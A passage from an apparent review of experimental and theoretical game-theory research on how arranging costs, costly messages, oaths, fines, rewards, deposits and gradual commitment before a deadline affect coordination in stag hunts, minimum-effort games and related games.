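For N = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, the limit is 10 when all five must sign, which is the group's entire gain from full contribution. The limit falls to 2.22 when four must sign and to zero when three must sign. If proposers pay, free-riding on the arranging cost keeps the limit at 0.88 for every value of F. The ratio of 10 to 0.88 is 11.4, the same as in the technology game with five firms.

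In simulations with four signatures required and ε = 0.5, members who signed and contributed made up 97% of the population under the central system and 42% when proposers paid. In the second case, strategies that contribute nothing or only under a deal made up 45%, and the population cycled. Members who always contribute but never propose avoided the cost, so they displaced the proposers. Without proposers there were no deals, so free-riders displaced the contributors, and then proposers could spread again.

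The central system performed worse than the other one when it required only one or two signatures out of five. Players who refused to sign could then benefit from the few signers' contributions without paying for the deal, and free-riding became the most common behavior. A central arranger therefore has to require broader participation than individual proposers do. This requirement matters less in the minimum-effort game, where non-signers do not gain at the signers' expense.

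Han and colleagues assumed that the arranging cost was the same in both systems and that the authority had no other expenses. A real arranger also has to recover the cost of failed attempts, since members pay only when a deal forms. If 57% of attempts succeed, as under unanimity in the experiment by Gerber and colleagues, each successful deal has to bring in 1.75 times the cost of an attempt.

An arranger without competitors could also charge much more than its costs. In the example with five required signatures, a fee just under 10 would still meet the condition, but the members would keep almost none of their gains from cooperating. Han and colleagues mention that the profits might attract rival institutions, which could push the fee down.

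### Waiting for someone else to pay

Experiments with costly messages show how people respond to this kind of cost, but they don't test binding agreements, because players can still ignore what they told each other.

The clearest evidence of free-riding comes from an anti-coordination game in *Speech Is Silver, Silence Is Golden* (Andersson and Holm, 2013). The 62 subjects played in pairs and changed partners every round. Each pair faced two markets, and each player earned 24 if they entered different markets and 8 if they entered the same one. Players could also enter both markets or neither, but pairs rarely coordinated on one player taking both. Before choosing, players had 90 seconds to chat, and anyone who sent at least one message paid a fee of 0, 3 or 5, depending on the treatment.

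| | Free messages | Fee of 3 | Fee of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to the first message | 2–7 seconds | 34–37 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Only one player sent messages | 0–2% | 52–56% | 57% |
| Nobody sent a message | 0% | 1–4% | 4% |
| Average earnings | 21.5–23.6 | 19.5–20.0 | 18.4 |

Without any chat, players earned between 11.4 and 13.2, depending on the session, so even the more expensive messages were well worth their price. But when messages carried a fee, many players waited for their partner to write first. One subject told a partner who had opened with a vague message, "well done, you got me to write as well."

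If players had to decide simultaneously whether to send a message, each would stay silent with probability c/12 in equilibrium, where c is the fee. Both would be silent in 6% of pairs at a fee of 3 and in 17% at a fee of 5. Both players actually stayed silent less often than that, probably because they could watch the clock and send a message late. More often, both paid, in 39% to 47% of pairs, though a single message can settle who enters which market. The fees account for roughly half of the gap between actual earnings and 24, and failures to coordinate account for the rest.

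### When the option to pay is enough

In the stag hunt, players sometimes coordinate without anyone paying. In *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages*, Blume, Kriss and Weber (2016) had 250 subjects play the game for 40 rounds with changing partners. Players earned 1,000 points each if both chose stag, nothing for choosing stag alone, and 800 for choosing hare, whatever their partner did. In most treatments, each player could first send a message naming one of the two actions.

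| Cost of a message | Players who sent a message for stag | Players who chose stag |
|---|---|---|
| No messages possible | – | 42% |
| 0 | 89% | 87% |
| 10 | 24% | 83% |
| 100 | 11% | 76% |
| 300 | 5% | 28% |

Charging 10 points per message, which is 5% of the 200 points a player could gain from hunting stag instead of hare, eliminated most messages. Yet the share of players who chose stag did not differ significantly between costs of 0, 10 and 100 points. It collapsed only when a message cost more than the possible gain.

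Blume and colleagues explain this by forward induction, which means interpreting a player's earlier choice as part of a sensible plan. Suppose messages cost 100 and both players expect to stay silent and hunt hare, earning 800 each. If one player unexpectedly pays for a message, hunting hare would leave the sender with only 700. The partner can infer that the sender plans to hunt stag, since only stag can make the message worthwhile. The partner then hunts stag too, and the sender earns 900 after paying for the message. Staying silent and hunting hare is therefore unstable, because either player can gain by sending a message.

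Paying for messages is unstable as well. Suppose both players expect to send one and hunt stag, which would earn them 900 each. A player who unexpectedly stays silent must be hoping for at least 900, and only stag can provide that. The partner can then hunt stag without receiving a message, so the message is unnecessary. This reasoning rules out every equilibrium without randomization except silence followed by stag. The argument fails when a message costs 300, because no player could ever recover that cost, so the partner learns nothing from silence.

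The effect was already present in the first round, which supports this account and means that learning from experience cannot be the main cause. In that round, when messages cost 10 or 100, players in pairs that exchanged none were 22 to 24 percentage points more likely to choose stag than players who could not send messages. However, players did not fully trust silence. When neither player sent a message at a cost of 10, hunting stag earned an average of 809 points, barely more than the 800 from hare. The comparison with the treatment without messages is also less reliable than it looks from the averages, because one of that treatment's three sessions settled on stag.

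If the result carries over to binding agreements, having a deal available at a moderate price could help two players in a stag hunt even if they never make one. The share of players who make deals would then understate the value of having the option. Leaving the deal unused cannot help players coordinate in the same way in an anti-coordination game, because it does not settle who takes which role.

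### Groups that fail to pay

Kriss, Blume and Weber suspect that their result does not extend beyond pairs. In *Coordination with decentralized costly communication* (2016), they tested costly messages in a minimum-effort game with nine players. Even small costs made players send far fewer messages. Players sent more messages and coordinated efficiently more often when their firm paid most, but not all, of the cost. The researchers conclude that a large but incomplete subsidy can be the best policy for a firm.

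*Organizational coordination and costly communication with boundedly rational agents* (Dietrichson and Jochem, 2014) presents a model in which even small communication costs can leave a group at the lowest effort in the long run, and often do. Players look only one round ahead and send a message only if they expect it to change the group's behavior by enough to cover its cost. Each can also leave the messages to others. Making messages compulsory leads the group to the highest effort. Giving one leader the task also helps if the leader has enough credibility and expects the others to follow, which becomes harder in larger groups.

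Sharing the cost does not help if players see no need to pay it. In *The Persistence of "Bad" Precedents and the Need for Communication* (Fehr 2011), subjects first played a minimum-effort game in groups of three. The experiment then merged each group with another that had a different record. In one treatment, the six members voted on whether to introduce messages about their planned efforts, with a small fee charged to every member so that nobody could free-ride.

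Only about half of the subjects chose to pay for messages. Groups with messages mostly reached the highest effort, which earned each member 320 points a round before the fee, compared with 200 at the lowest effort. Groups without messages mostly failed to coordinate efficiently. Members of previously successful groups were especially likely to vote against messages, apparently because they had never experienced the problem that messages solve. When some of the groups without messages could vote again, only 28% of their members wanted messages. People may therefore reject a worthwhile deal even when its terms are fair and the cost is low.

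### Does a cost make promises more credible?

One argument for a cost is that it could screen out players who do not mean what they promise. Kirchsteiger, Legros and Aghadadashli (2021), in *Cheap Talk Is Not Cheap*, tested this with 200 subjects over 15 rounds. Each round, they randomly assigned every player to be a coordinator or a defector, and only that player knew which. Coordinators faced a stag hunt. Two coordinators earned 50 each if both chose the high action and 20 each if both chose the low one, and a player who chose high alone earned 10. Defectors earned more from the low action whatever their partner chose.

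Players in two of the treatments could promise to take the high action before choosing. The promise was free in one and cost 3 in the other. A defector could gain at most 4 by luring a partner into the high action, while a coordinator could gain up to 30 by coordinating on it. In theory, the fee should deter defectors and help coordinators recognize each other. The highest equilibrium payoff for coordinators was 32 with the fee and 30 without it.

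| | Free promises | Promises cost 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinators who promised | 82% | 49% |
| Defectors who promised | 43% | 4% |
| Pairs of coordinators who both chose the high action | 81% | 63% |
| Average payoff of coordinators | 30.8 | 26.8 |

The fee screened out defectors, and coordinators trusted a promise more when it had cost something. If only the partner had promised, coordinators chose the high action 87% of the time with the fee and 76% without it. But the fee also stopped half of the coordinators from promising, and this effect was larger. Coordinators still earned more with the fee than the 21.7 points they averaged when no promises were possible. They earned 4 points less than with free promises, and the fees themselves explain only about 1.5 of those points.

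Free promises worked better than the theory predicted because more than half of the defectors did not make false promises. Kirchsteiger and colleagues therefore built a model in which half of all players always keep their promises. In that model, pairs of coordinators reach the good outcome 100% of the time with free promises and 84% with the fee. This gap of 16 percentage points is close to the observed 18, although both predicted rates are higher than the observed ones. The close match is weaker evidence for the model because the researchers took the figure of one half from the same experiment.

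A high cost for arranging a deal is a poor way to make the deal credible, because it discourages honest players as well as dishonest ones from making promises. A breach penalty, by contrast, costs nothing to players who keep their word.

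## How strong the enforcement must be

How strongly an agreement must be enforced depends on how much a player can gain by breaking it. In a coordination game that gain is often small or zero, so a small penalty can be enough, and sometimes a promise is enough. Free messages are the least binding. An oath adds a moral obligation, and a penalty or deposit adds a financial one. Full enforcement removes the option to deviate.

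### Promises without a penalty

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues tested free messages in a stag hunt in *Communication in coordination games* (1992). Players earned 1,000 points each if both hunted stag, while a player who hunted hare was certain to earn 800. Before playing, one player or both could announce what they intended to choose. *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (1989), also by Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, tested such messages in a game where the two players preferred different outcomes.

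| | No messages | One player sends | Both players send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt: pairs reaching the efficient outcome | 0% | 53% | 90% |
| Battle of the sexes: pairs reaching either equilibrium | 48% | 95% | 55% |

The stag hunt figures come from *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) and cover the last 11 of 22 rounds. *Coordination with Communication under Oath* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2018) puts the one-way figure for the same experiment at 65%. The battle of the sexes figures come from Agranov's survey, *Communication in Games*.

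In the stag hunt, each player wants reassurance about the other, so it helps if both send messages. In the battle of the sexes, a message from one player settles whose favorite the pair will choose, but if both send messages, they may just repeat their disagreement.

Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, describes a model by Joseph Farrell in which two-way messages help only a little in this case. The players announce their plans at the same time. If they name the same event, they both go there. Otherwise they play as if they had never spoken. Suppose the music fan and the football fan each get 3 from meeting at their own favorite event and 1 from meeting at the other's. Each would then name their own favorite 90% of the time, and messages would raise the coordination rate from 37.5% to only 49%. More rounds of messages could never raise it above 50%,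 because players hold out more for their own favorite when they can try again. A penalty for breaking promises would not help this couple, because they have trouble agreeing on a promise in the first place.

Messages are less trustworthy if a player can gain by misleading the partner. Robert Aumann argued that a promise to hunt stag should carry no information when a hare hunter also prefers the partner to hunt stag, because players would then promise stag whatever they planned to do. Charness tested this with three stag hunts. Players earned 90 each if both chose stag and 70 each if both chose hare. A player who chose hare while the partner chose stag earned 80. Subjects played ten rounds with changing partners, and one player in each pair could send a written message.

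Despite Aumann's argument, pairs reached the efficient outcome 86% of the time with messages and 13% to 21% without them, depending on the payoffs. Players who announced stag chose it 94% of the time. But the messages were much less effective when senders had to make their choice before writing. Receivers may have been more suspicious in that case, or promising may no longer have influenced what senders did.

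Some evidence for such games is less favorable. Charness also describes an experiment by Clark and colleagues in which both players sent messages in a game with the same incentive to mislead. The share of players choosing stag rose from 19% to 42%, well short of the results in the 1992 experiment. After both players had announced stag, they chose it only 50% of the time, compared with 96% when Clark and colleagues repeated the 1992 game, in which a hare hunter earns the same whatever the partner does.

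To check whether people feel bound by a written promise alone, Charness ran the same procedure with a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation paid 90 each, but a player who defected against a cooperating partner earned 120. Senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time and kept only 12% of those promises. Both players cooperated in 2 of 90 pairings. Promises were therefore much more reliable when players expected to lose by breaking them.

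Unequal benefits can also make promises less effective. Agranov reports that messages helped much less in a stag hunt where only one player gained from moving to the efficient outcome. A promise gives the other player no share of that gain, while a deal can include compensation for that player. In chicken, one-way messages raised coordination on an equilibrium only from 48% to 53%. The efficient outcome of that game is not an equilibrium, so a player who promises to do their part in reaching it has a reason to break the promise.

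In the minimum-effort game, Blume and Ortmann let all nine members of a group send a number from 1 to 7 and showed everyone the count for each number before they chose their effort. These messages helped groups reach the highest effort, although members did not always send the same number. Agranov's comparison across studies suggests that messages improve coordination more in pairs than in larger groups, but no experiment had tested the effect of group size directly.

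### An oath to tell the truth

Jacquemet and colleagues tested whether an oath makes free messages more effective. In their game, a receiver decides whether to rely on a sender. The payoffs in euros, with the receiver's first, are:

| | Sender is reliable | Sender is unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver relies | 10, 5 | 3, 4.75 |
| Receiver plays safe | 9.75, 3 | 9.75, 3 |

The sender never gains by being unreliable. But relying on the sender raises the receiver's payoff by only 0.25 if the sender is reliable and lowers it by 6.75 if not, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of an unreliable sender is below 3.6%.

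Subjects played ten rounds, each with a new partner. Before every round, the sender could announce a choice or send a message that left it open. In the oath treatment, the researchers asked each subject in private, before the experiment, to sign an oath to tell the truth throughout. Signing was voluntary and did not affect payment, and 90% signed. The results include those who refused.

| | No oath | Oath |
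|---|---|---|
| Efficient outcome, with messages | 52.7% | 75.0% |
| Either equilibrium, with messages | 66.0% | 79.3% |
| Rounds in which the sender announced a choice truthfully | 75.7% | 93.7% |
| Efficient outcome, without messages | 41.3% | 35.7% |

Jacquemet and colleagues describe the improvement as nearly 50%. The efficient outcome became 22 percentage points more common, a relative increase of 42%. Coordination on either equilibrium rose by only 20% in relative terms, because some pairs without the oath had coordinated on the worse equilibrium.

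The oath seems to have worked by making messages more believable. Under the oath, 80% of senders were reliable in all ten rounds, compared with 43% without it, and receivers trusted the messages more. The oath had no significant effect when players could not send messages, so it did not simply make them more cooperative. Wording the messages as promises, without an oath, also had no effect.

Each treatment with messages had 60 subjects. Those in the treatment without the oath came from an earlier experiment, and most of the oath sessions took place later, so differences between the groups may have contributed to the result. The game was also a favorable setting for an oath, because senders had no financial reason to lie.

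Receivers under oath behaved much like people who played the same game against a computer whose behavior was certain. This suggests that distrust was not the main cause of the remaining failures to coordinate, and that stronger enforcement would not have prevented many of them.

### What a penalty has to outweigh

A financial penalty can be small if breaking the deal brings no gain. In the stag hunt where stag pays 10 and hare 8, a breach penalty above 3 makes stag risk dominant. In the prisoner's dilemma version, the penalty has to exceed 5 to do the same. If it is below 2, hare remains the better choice whatever the partner does.

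The fake committers in the technology model of Ogbo and colleagues accept a deal and then choose the same technology as the proposer. Take the market with b_H = 6 and α = 0.5, so that b = 5, c = 1 and a = 2, and let the arranging cost ε be 1. The payoffs to the first firm are:

| | Partner is a proposer | Partner breaks deals |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 2.5 | 1 + δ |
| Firm that breaks deals | 2 − δ | 2 |

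Even without a penalty, a firm that accepts a proposer's deal earns 2.5 by keeping it and only 2 by breaking it, because a firm that breaks the deal collides with its partner and gives up the compensation. The penalty is needed because a broken deal also hurts the proposer, who has paid 1 to arrange it. Without a penalty, the proposer would end up with 1 and the firm that broke the deal with 2. Imitation could then favor firms that break deals, even though they would have earned more by keeping them.

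Proposers pass the test of risk dominance if 2.5 + 1 + δ is greater than 2 − δ + 2, which means that δ must exceed 0.25. Applied to both kinds of fake committer, the test gives the general bound

δ > (3ε − b − c + 2·max(a, d)) / 4.

The bound rises with the arranging cost ε because a broken deal then wastes more of the proposer's money. At α = 0.5, the bound is (3ε − 2) / 4 for both b_H = 6 and b_H = 3, so deals that cost less than 0.67 need no penalty. At ε = 2, where the model's other condition stops deals from spreading, the bound is 1, which is half the deal's value to the pair before subtracting the arranging cost.

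The size of the penalty needed also depends on who receives it. In the example, a penalty paid to a court would have to exceed 0.5 instead of 0.25, because it would not compensate the proposer. If the proposer could collect the penalty only half of the time, it would likewise have to be twice as large.

Ogbo and colleagues used a penalty of 6 in their main simulations, which is 24 times the bound at ε = 1. Their results for fair deals therefore describe a market with very strong enforcement. They also varied the penalty and found that when competition was fierce, proposers did well over a wider range of penalties and arranging costs.

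### Taking the better role and not paying

The small bound applies only to firms that break a deal by choosing the same option as their partner. A firm can also break a deal by taking H as agreed but not paying the compensation it owes. Firms cheat this way in the 2025 model of Ogbo and colleagues.

A firm that does so earns b − ε/2 instead of the honest firm's (b + c − ε) / 2. The gain from cheating is

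(b − c) / 2,

which is 2 when b = 5 and c = 1. The partner loses the same amount. A fine must therefore be at least 2 to deter a firm that expects its partner to keep the deal, compared with the bound of 0.25 for collisions.

If two such firms meet, both choose H and collide, which can make cheating less attractive. These are the figures for the two markets at α = 0.5:

| | b_H = 3 | b_H = 6 |
|---|---|---|
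| Gain from cheating if the partner is honest | 0.5 | 2 |
| Gain from cheating if the partner also cheats | −0.5 | 1 |
| Fine at which neither strategy is risk dominant | 0 | 1.5 |
| Fine that deters cheating whatever the partner does | 0.5 | 2 |

With b_H = 3, the technology problem is a real coordination game, and a firm is better off taking L without compensation than colliding with another cheat. Honest firms can therefore persist with very little enforcement, although some cheating would continue in a large population unless the fine were at least 0.5. With b_H = 6, cheating is the better choice whatever the partner does, so the deal needs much stronger enforcement.

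Compensation creates the same problem in groups. Ogbo and colleagues left firms that break deals out of their group model, reasoning that firms do not gain by colliding. In the example with five firms, room for two with H, and b_H = 6, a firm that took H instead of its assigned L would earn 1 instead of 2.6. But a firm that was assigned H could keep 5 instead of 2.6 by withholding its compensation. The results for groups therefore depend on a penalty of at least 2.4 for not paying, or some other way to ensure payment.

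### Rewards, fines and the decision to join

An institution that wants firms to coordinate can pay them for joining a deal, reward those that keep it, or fine those that break it. Ogbo and colleagues gave the institution a limited budget, u, for each firm. A share, γ, rewarded joining, and the rest went to either rewards for keeping deals or fines for breaking them.

When the whole budget went toward compliance, a larger budget increased coordination, and rewards did better than fines. When the budget was split between joining and compliance, coordination stayed low in the market with b_H = 6 and u = 1, regardless of the split. In the market with b_H = 3, rewards kept coordination near its maximum until more than 90% of the budget went to joining. Fines worked best in that market when about 60% went to joining.

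The payoffs suggest that incentives to coordinate are weaker in the b_H = 6 market than in the b_H = 3 market, although Ogbo and colleagues describe them as stronger. With b_H = 6, honest firms are risk dominant over cheats only if the fine or reward exceeds 1.5, and the institution had only 1 to spend per firm. With b_H = 3, any positive amount is enough, so the institution could use most of its budget to attract firms.

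The abstract of the 2025 paper concludes that rewards consistently produce more coordination than punishments. The paper's maps of different budgets and splits give a less consistent picture:

| | b_H = 3 | b_H = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest lead for rewards | 31 percentage points | 1.5 points |
| Largest lead for fines | 11 points | 7.5 points |

With b_H = 6, fines usually did slightly better than rewards at moderate splits of the budget. With b_H = 3, rewards outperformed fines by the most when about 10% of the budget went to joining, and fines outperformed rewards by the most when about 60% did.

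The comparison also favors rewards because it counts a reward and a fine of the same size as equally expensive. An institution has to pay rewards to every firm that keeps its deal, but it never has to impose a fine that deters all cheating. With b_H = 3 and ε = 1, a pair's deal gains it 1 after the arranging cost, compared with both firms choosing H. A reward of 1 per firm would cost the institution 2, twice the pair's gain. The model leaves out the expenses of fines, such as monitoring and collection.

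Another weakness of fines is that players can avoid them by refusing to join the agreement. Han (2021) studied this in a prisoner's dilemma in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*. Two cooperators earned 1 each, and two defectors earned nothing. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 2 and the cooperator lost 1. Before playing, players could join an agreement to cooperate, and if both joined, they shared its cost ε.

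A fine or reward had to exceed 1 for players who kept the agreement to be risk dominant over those who broke it. Once it did, the highest workable arranging cost depended on the type of incentive:

| Fine or reward | Limit on ε with fines | Limit on ε with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |

A larger reward makes joining more attractive, so players will accept a more expensive agreement. A larger fine does not have this effect because players who refuse the agreement never pay the fine.

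However, a high limit is not always an advantage. Cooperation is worth only 2 to the pair, so an agreement that costs more than 2 leaves the players and the institution worse off in total, even if it makes everyone cooperate. When agreements are expensive, the higher cooperation rates under rewards therefore overstate the benefit of rewards.

In Han's simulations, spending part of the budget on players who joined usually increased cooperation. It helped more with fines than with rewards, since fines alone give nobody a reason to join. The best share to spend on joining rose with the cost of arranging an agreement. Spending everything on compliance was better only when both the budget and this cost were low. A budget of 0.5 was too small to prevent defection from dominating with either fines or rewards.

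These results are less relevant to a stag hunt with equal payoffs, where the institution would need to spend less on compliance but might still have to help with the cost of arranging the agreement.

### Deposits and stronger pledges

Players can fund enforcement themselves by paying a deposit that they get back if they keep the deal. A deposit gives them the same incentive to comply as a fine of equal size, but nobody has to collect money from an unwilling player afterward. If everyone keeps the deal, the only expense is running the system.

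In the technology game, a deposit of 2 would deter a firm from withholding the compensation it owes in the market with b_H = 6, and 0.5 would be enough with b_H = 3. If the partner received the forfeited deposit, it would get exactly what it was owed. The firm with H could also give the compensation to a third party in advance, so that the firm could not withhold it, and the third party could pay the partner once the partner had taken L.

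Deposits require players to have money before they earn anything from the deal, and someone who can hold that money safely and judge whether each player has kept the agreement. Judging this is fairly easy when the agreement names a technology or a payment, but harder when it concerns effort that others cannot observe. Like fines, deposits do not encourage players who refuse the agreement to join, and a large deposit may discourage them.

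Experiments on public goods games, which are social dilemmas, offer some indirect support for stronger commitment. In a 1994 experiment by Chen and Komorita, group members could make pledges before deciding how much to contribute. According to Ogbo and colleagues, pledges increased cooperation, and the size of the effect depended on how far members had to commit. Ogbo and colleagues also cite Cherry and McEvoy's 2013 study of deposits as evidence that agreements need sufficient enforcement to increase cooperation. A stag hunt probably needs less enforcement than these experiments suggest, but they are a closer guide to deals with compensation, where the player who owes the money gains by not paying.

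### When players cannot change their minds

In a minimum-effort contest run by Sherstyuk and colleagues, eight subjects competed for four places by proposing efforts from 1 to 7, and a random draw settled ties. In the treatment with full enforcement, the winners had to carry out their proposals. Otherwise, they could revise them after learning the lowest winning proposal.

| How the players were chosen | Groups | Average minimum effort | Average payoff |
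|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 8 | 2.79 | 80 |
| Random draw after all eight chose an effort | 6 | 3.11 | 77 |
| Highest proposals, revisable | 5 | 5.33 | 103 |
| Highest proposals, binding | 5 | 6.97 | 130 |

With binding proposals, all five groups reached the highest effort by the second round. With revisable proposals, two of the five groups reached it immediately, while the other three had lower and unstable efforts. The difference in average minimum effort was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), which is unsurprising with five groups per treatment. The experiment therefore gives only tentative evidence that binding proposals work better than revisable ones in such a contest.

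Every subject in the revisable treatment proposed 7 in every round, whatever effort they later chose. Subjects who proposed less would have lost their chance of a place, so a proposal of 7 was poor evidence of a subject's plans. The contest may therefore have made these proposals less informative than ordinary messages, and so exaggerated the advantage of binding.

Binding proposals also worked so well because of the contest. Suppose all eight subjects propose 6. Each has a 50% chance of a place worth 120 cents, so the expected payoff is 60 cents. A subject who proposes 7 instead is certain of a place and earns 110 cents, even though the others contribute only 6. The same reasoning applies at every lower effort. If everyone else proposes 7, a subject who proposes less gets no place and earns nothing. Sherstyuk and colleagues prove that everyone proposing 7 is the only equilibrium when proposals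 are binding.

This argument depends on competition for places. If all players take part and make binding proposals at the same time, each proposal is a choice of effort, as in the original minimum-effort game. The treatment with the random draw comes close to this case. Subjects could not revise their efforts after the draw, but a higher effort did not improve their chance of a place. The average minimum effort was 3.11, which was not significantly higher than without selection.

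Making each player's choice irreversible is not enough to solve the coordination problem, because a player who commits to effort 7 still loses if someone else commits to 1. A deal avoids this risk by binding each player to high effort only if the others are bound too.

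## Committing gradually before a deadline

Players can also become bound without signing anything. On stock exchanges such as Nasdaq and Euronext, traders can post, change and withdraw orders for half an hour before the market opens. Everyone sees the posted orders, and only those not withdrawn by the opening are binding. A trader who tries to withdraw an order in the last few seconds may be too late. Every posted order therefore has some chance of becoming final, and that chance rises as the opening approaches.

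In *Revision Games*, Kamada and Kandori (2020) model players who prepare their actions before a deadline. Each player starts with a prepared action, gets chances to change it at random moments, and sees what the others have prepared. At the deadline, everyone carries out the action they last prepared, and only these final actions affect payoffs. In *Asynchronicity and coordination in common and opposing interest games*, Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2014) use this model to work out which equilibrium players reach in a coordination game.

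### Why the best outcome wins

One of their examples is a stag hunt in which hunting stag alone is very costly:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 2, 2 | −10, 1 |
| Hare | 1, −10 | 1, 1 |

Without a preparation phase, stag is worth choosing only if the partner is at least 11/12 (92%) likely to choose it. Yet Calcagno and colleagues prove that a long enough phase brings the probability that both players hunt stag as close to 1 as desired. Their theorem covers every two-player game with finitely many actions and one outcome that both players strictly prefer to all others. The result holds in every subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning one in which players would still want to follow their plans at any later moment, whatever had happened before.

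The proof works backward from the deadline. In the last moments, a player whose partner has prepared stag does best to prepare stag too, because the partner is very unlikely to get another chance to change. Slightly earlier, if both have prepared stag, each player knows that both will stay with it once they reach those last moments. Switching to hare cannot earn a player more than 2, and it might leave them with 1 if no other chance to switch comes. The partner is very unlikely to get a chance to leave stag in such a short interval, so the player has no reason to leave first. Repeating this argument for earlier moments shows that nobody ever leaves stag once both have prepared it.

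It also follows that a player who prepares stag can count on the partner to join at the next opportunity. The remaining risk is that no opportunity comes. Suppose each player gets one chance per minute on average, independently of the other, and the partner has prepared hare. With t minutes left, a player who prepares stag faces three possibilities:

- neither player gets another chance, with probability e^(−2t), and the lone stag hunter earns −10;
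- the partner gets the next chance and switches to stag, so both earn 2;
- the stag hunter gets the next chance and can go back to hare, which earns 1.

The last two are equally likely, so preparing stag is worth 1.5(1 − e^(−2t)) − 10e^(−2t) on average. This is more than the 1 from hare if at least 94 seconds remain. Until then, any player with a chance to revise prepares stag, even if the partner has not. After that, each player copies what the partner has prepared.

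If both players start with hare, the length of the phase makes a large difference:

| Length of the phase | Both hunt stag | Both hunt hare | One hunts stag alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 minutes | 34% | 64% | 2% |
| 3 minutes | 75% | 23% | 2% |
| 5 minutes | 97% | 3% | 0.3% |

A greater risk requires only a little more time. If a player who hunted stag alone lost 100 instead of 10, players would still be willing to be the first to switch to stag until 2 minutes and 39 seconds before the deadline, because the chance of ending up alone falls exponentially as the time left increases. More frequent chances to switch have the same effect as a longer phase. If the players can also choose their starting actions and the phase is long enough, both prepare stag at once and never change.

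Prepared actions differ from cheap talk because each one might become final. The players also need to know whom they are facing. Calcagno and colleagues contrast their result with models of large anonymous populations, where players settle on the risk-dominant outcome. A player in such a population cannot influence what future partners will do, and so has no reason to lead.

### When prepared actions do not bind

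The argument fails if players cannot see what their partner has prepared. A player who cannot see the partner switch to stag has no reason to follow, so the possible outcomes are the same as in the original game.

It also fails if both players always revise at the same moments. If each expects the other to prepare hare at every opportunity, preparing stag achieves nothing, because the partner never has to respond to a stag choice already in place. Any equilibrium of the original game can then still be the outcome.

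Always preparing hare can remain an equilibrium even if players only occasionally revise at the same time. Suppose some of a player's chances to revise coincide with the partner's, and the player cannot tell which ones. A player who sees that the partner has prepared stag must then worry that the partner is switching to hare at that moment. For the game in the table above, the formula from Calcagno and colleagues implies that always preparing hare remains an equilibrium if more than one in 12 of each player's chances coincides with the partner's. In the milder stag hunt with payoffs of 10 and 8, the threshold is one in five. In general, this threshold equals the highest probability of the partner choosing hare at which stag is still a best response in the original game.

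An experiment by Biais and colleagues, which Calcagno and colleagues cite, fits this account. Traders had a single round of simultaneous communication before the market opened, which was fully binding in one version and non-binding in the other. Both efficient and inefficient outcomes occurred. Binding proposals did better in the contest run by Sherstyuk and colleagues, but its players were competing for places.

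Gradual commitment cannot replace enforcement in a two-action prisoner's dilemma. When a player has finitely many actions and one is best whatever the partner does, the player ends up taking it, with or without a preparation phase. In the technology market with b_H = 6 and α = 0.5, both firms would therefore end up with H. Kamada and Kandori show that players can cooperate in revision games, but in their model players choose from a continuous range of actions and so can adjust their cooperation by small amounts.

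### Who gives in when players prefer different outcomes

Calcagno and colleagues also study two-by-two games with two equilibria that the players rank differently, such as the battle of the sexes. In almost all such games, a long preparation phase leads to the equilibrium preferred by the player who can hold out closer to the deadline.

Take the music fan and the football fan, who earn 3 from meeting at their own favorite, 1 from meeting at the other's, and nothing if they miss each other. Each has prepared their own favorite. Near the deadline, either would rather give in than risk missing the other, while earlier there is still time to wait for the other to give in. The moment at which a player stops holding out depends on three payoffs: g from the favorite outcome, w from the other equilibrium, and m if both insist. If this player gets λ₁ chances per minute on average and the partner gets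 λ₂, the player holds out until the minutes left fall to

ln[((λ₁/λ₂)(w − m) + g − m) / (g − w)] / (λ₁ + λ₂).

For the couple, this gives:

| Situation | Music fan holds out until | Football fan holds out until | They meet at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both get one chance per minute | 21 seconds left | 21 seconds left | Either event |
| Football fan gets two chances per minute | 11 seconds left | 18 seconds left | The concert |
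| Music fan gets 0.5 from going to the concert alone | 12 seconds left | 21 seconds left | The concert |
| Music fan gets 5 from meeting at the concert | 12 seconds left | 21 seconds left | The concert |

Both players can work out who would hold out longer, so the weaker one gives in at the first opportunity. A player with fewer chances to revise is stronger, because their partner cannot rely on them to give in before time runs out. A player is also stronger if they care less about failing to meet or more about getting their favorite outcome.

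In the first row, neither player has an advantage and several equilibria remain, so the theorem fails when the players are most alike. But any small difference between them is enough to leave only one equilibrium.

The result also applies to anti-coordination games. With b_H = 3 and α = 0.5, the two technology firms would choose different technologies without paying to arrange a deal. If one firm could revise less often than the other, it would take H and earn 2, while its competitor would earn 1. A fair deal with an arranging cost of 0.2 would give each firm 1.4, so the slower firm would prefer gradual commitment and the faster one would prefer the deal. If firms could choose how often to revise, each would try to be less flexible than the other, and they would again disagree over who takes which role.

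The 2014 model assumes that both players know all the payoffs. *Information Transmission in Revision Games* (2019) instead lets only one player know the true state of the world. When both players want the same outcome, the informed player reveals the state by preparing the action that matches it, but tries to match the partner instead if the deadline is close. When the players want different outcomes, the informed player behaves similarly if they have fewer chances to revise than the partner. If the partner has fewer, the informed player may reveal nothing.

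### Larger groups

With more than two players, one player who prepares the best action may not get the others to follow, because several of them still have to move. Calcagno and colleagues give a condition under which the group still reaches the best outcome, which depends on how similar the members' interests are. For each outcome, they calculate how much each member loses compared with the best outcome, as a share of the most that member could lose. K is the largest ratio between two members' shares at the same outcome. It equals 1 when everyone has the same payoffs and rises as their interests diverge.

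If all n members get chances equally often, the condition is

K < (n − 1) / (n − 2).

The limit is 2 for three players, 1.5 for four and about 1.08 for 15. Groups whose members have identical payoffs are always within it, but a large group can exceed it even if its members' payoffs differ only slightly.

A three-player example shows what can go wrong. Each player chooses a or b:

| Final choices | Payoffs |
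|---|---|
| All choose a | 1 each |
| Two choose a | −1 each |
| One chooses a | −1 for that player, 0 for the other two |
| All choose b | −1 each |

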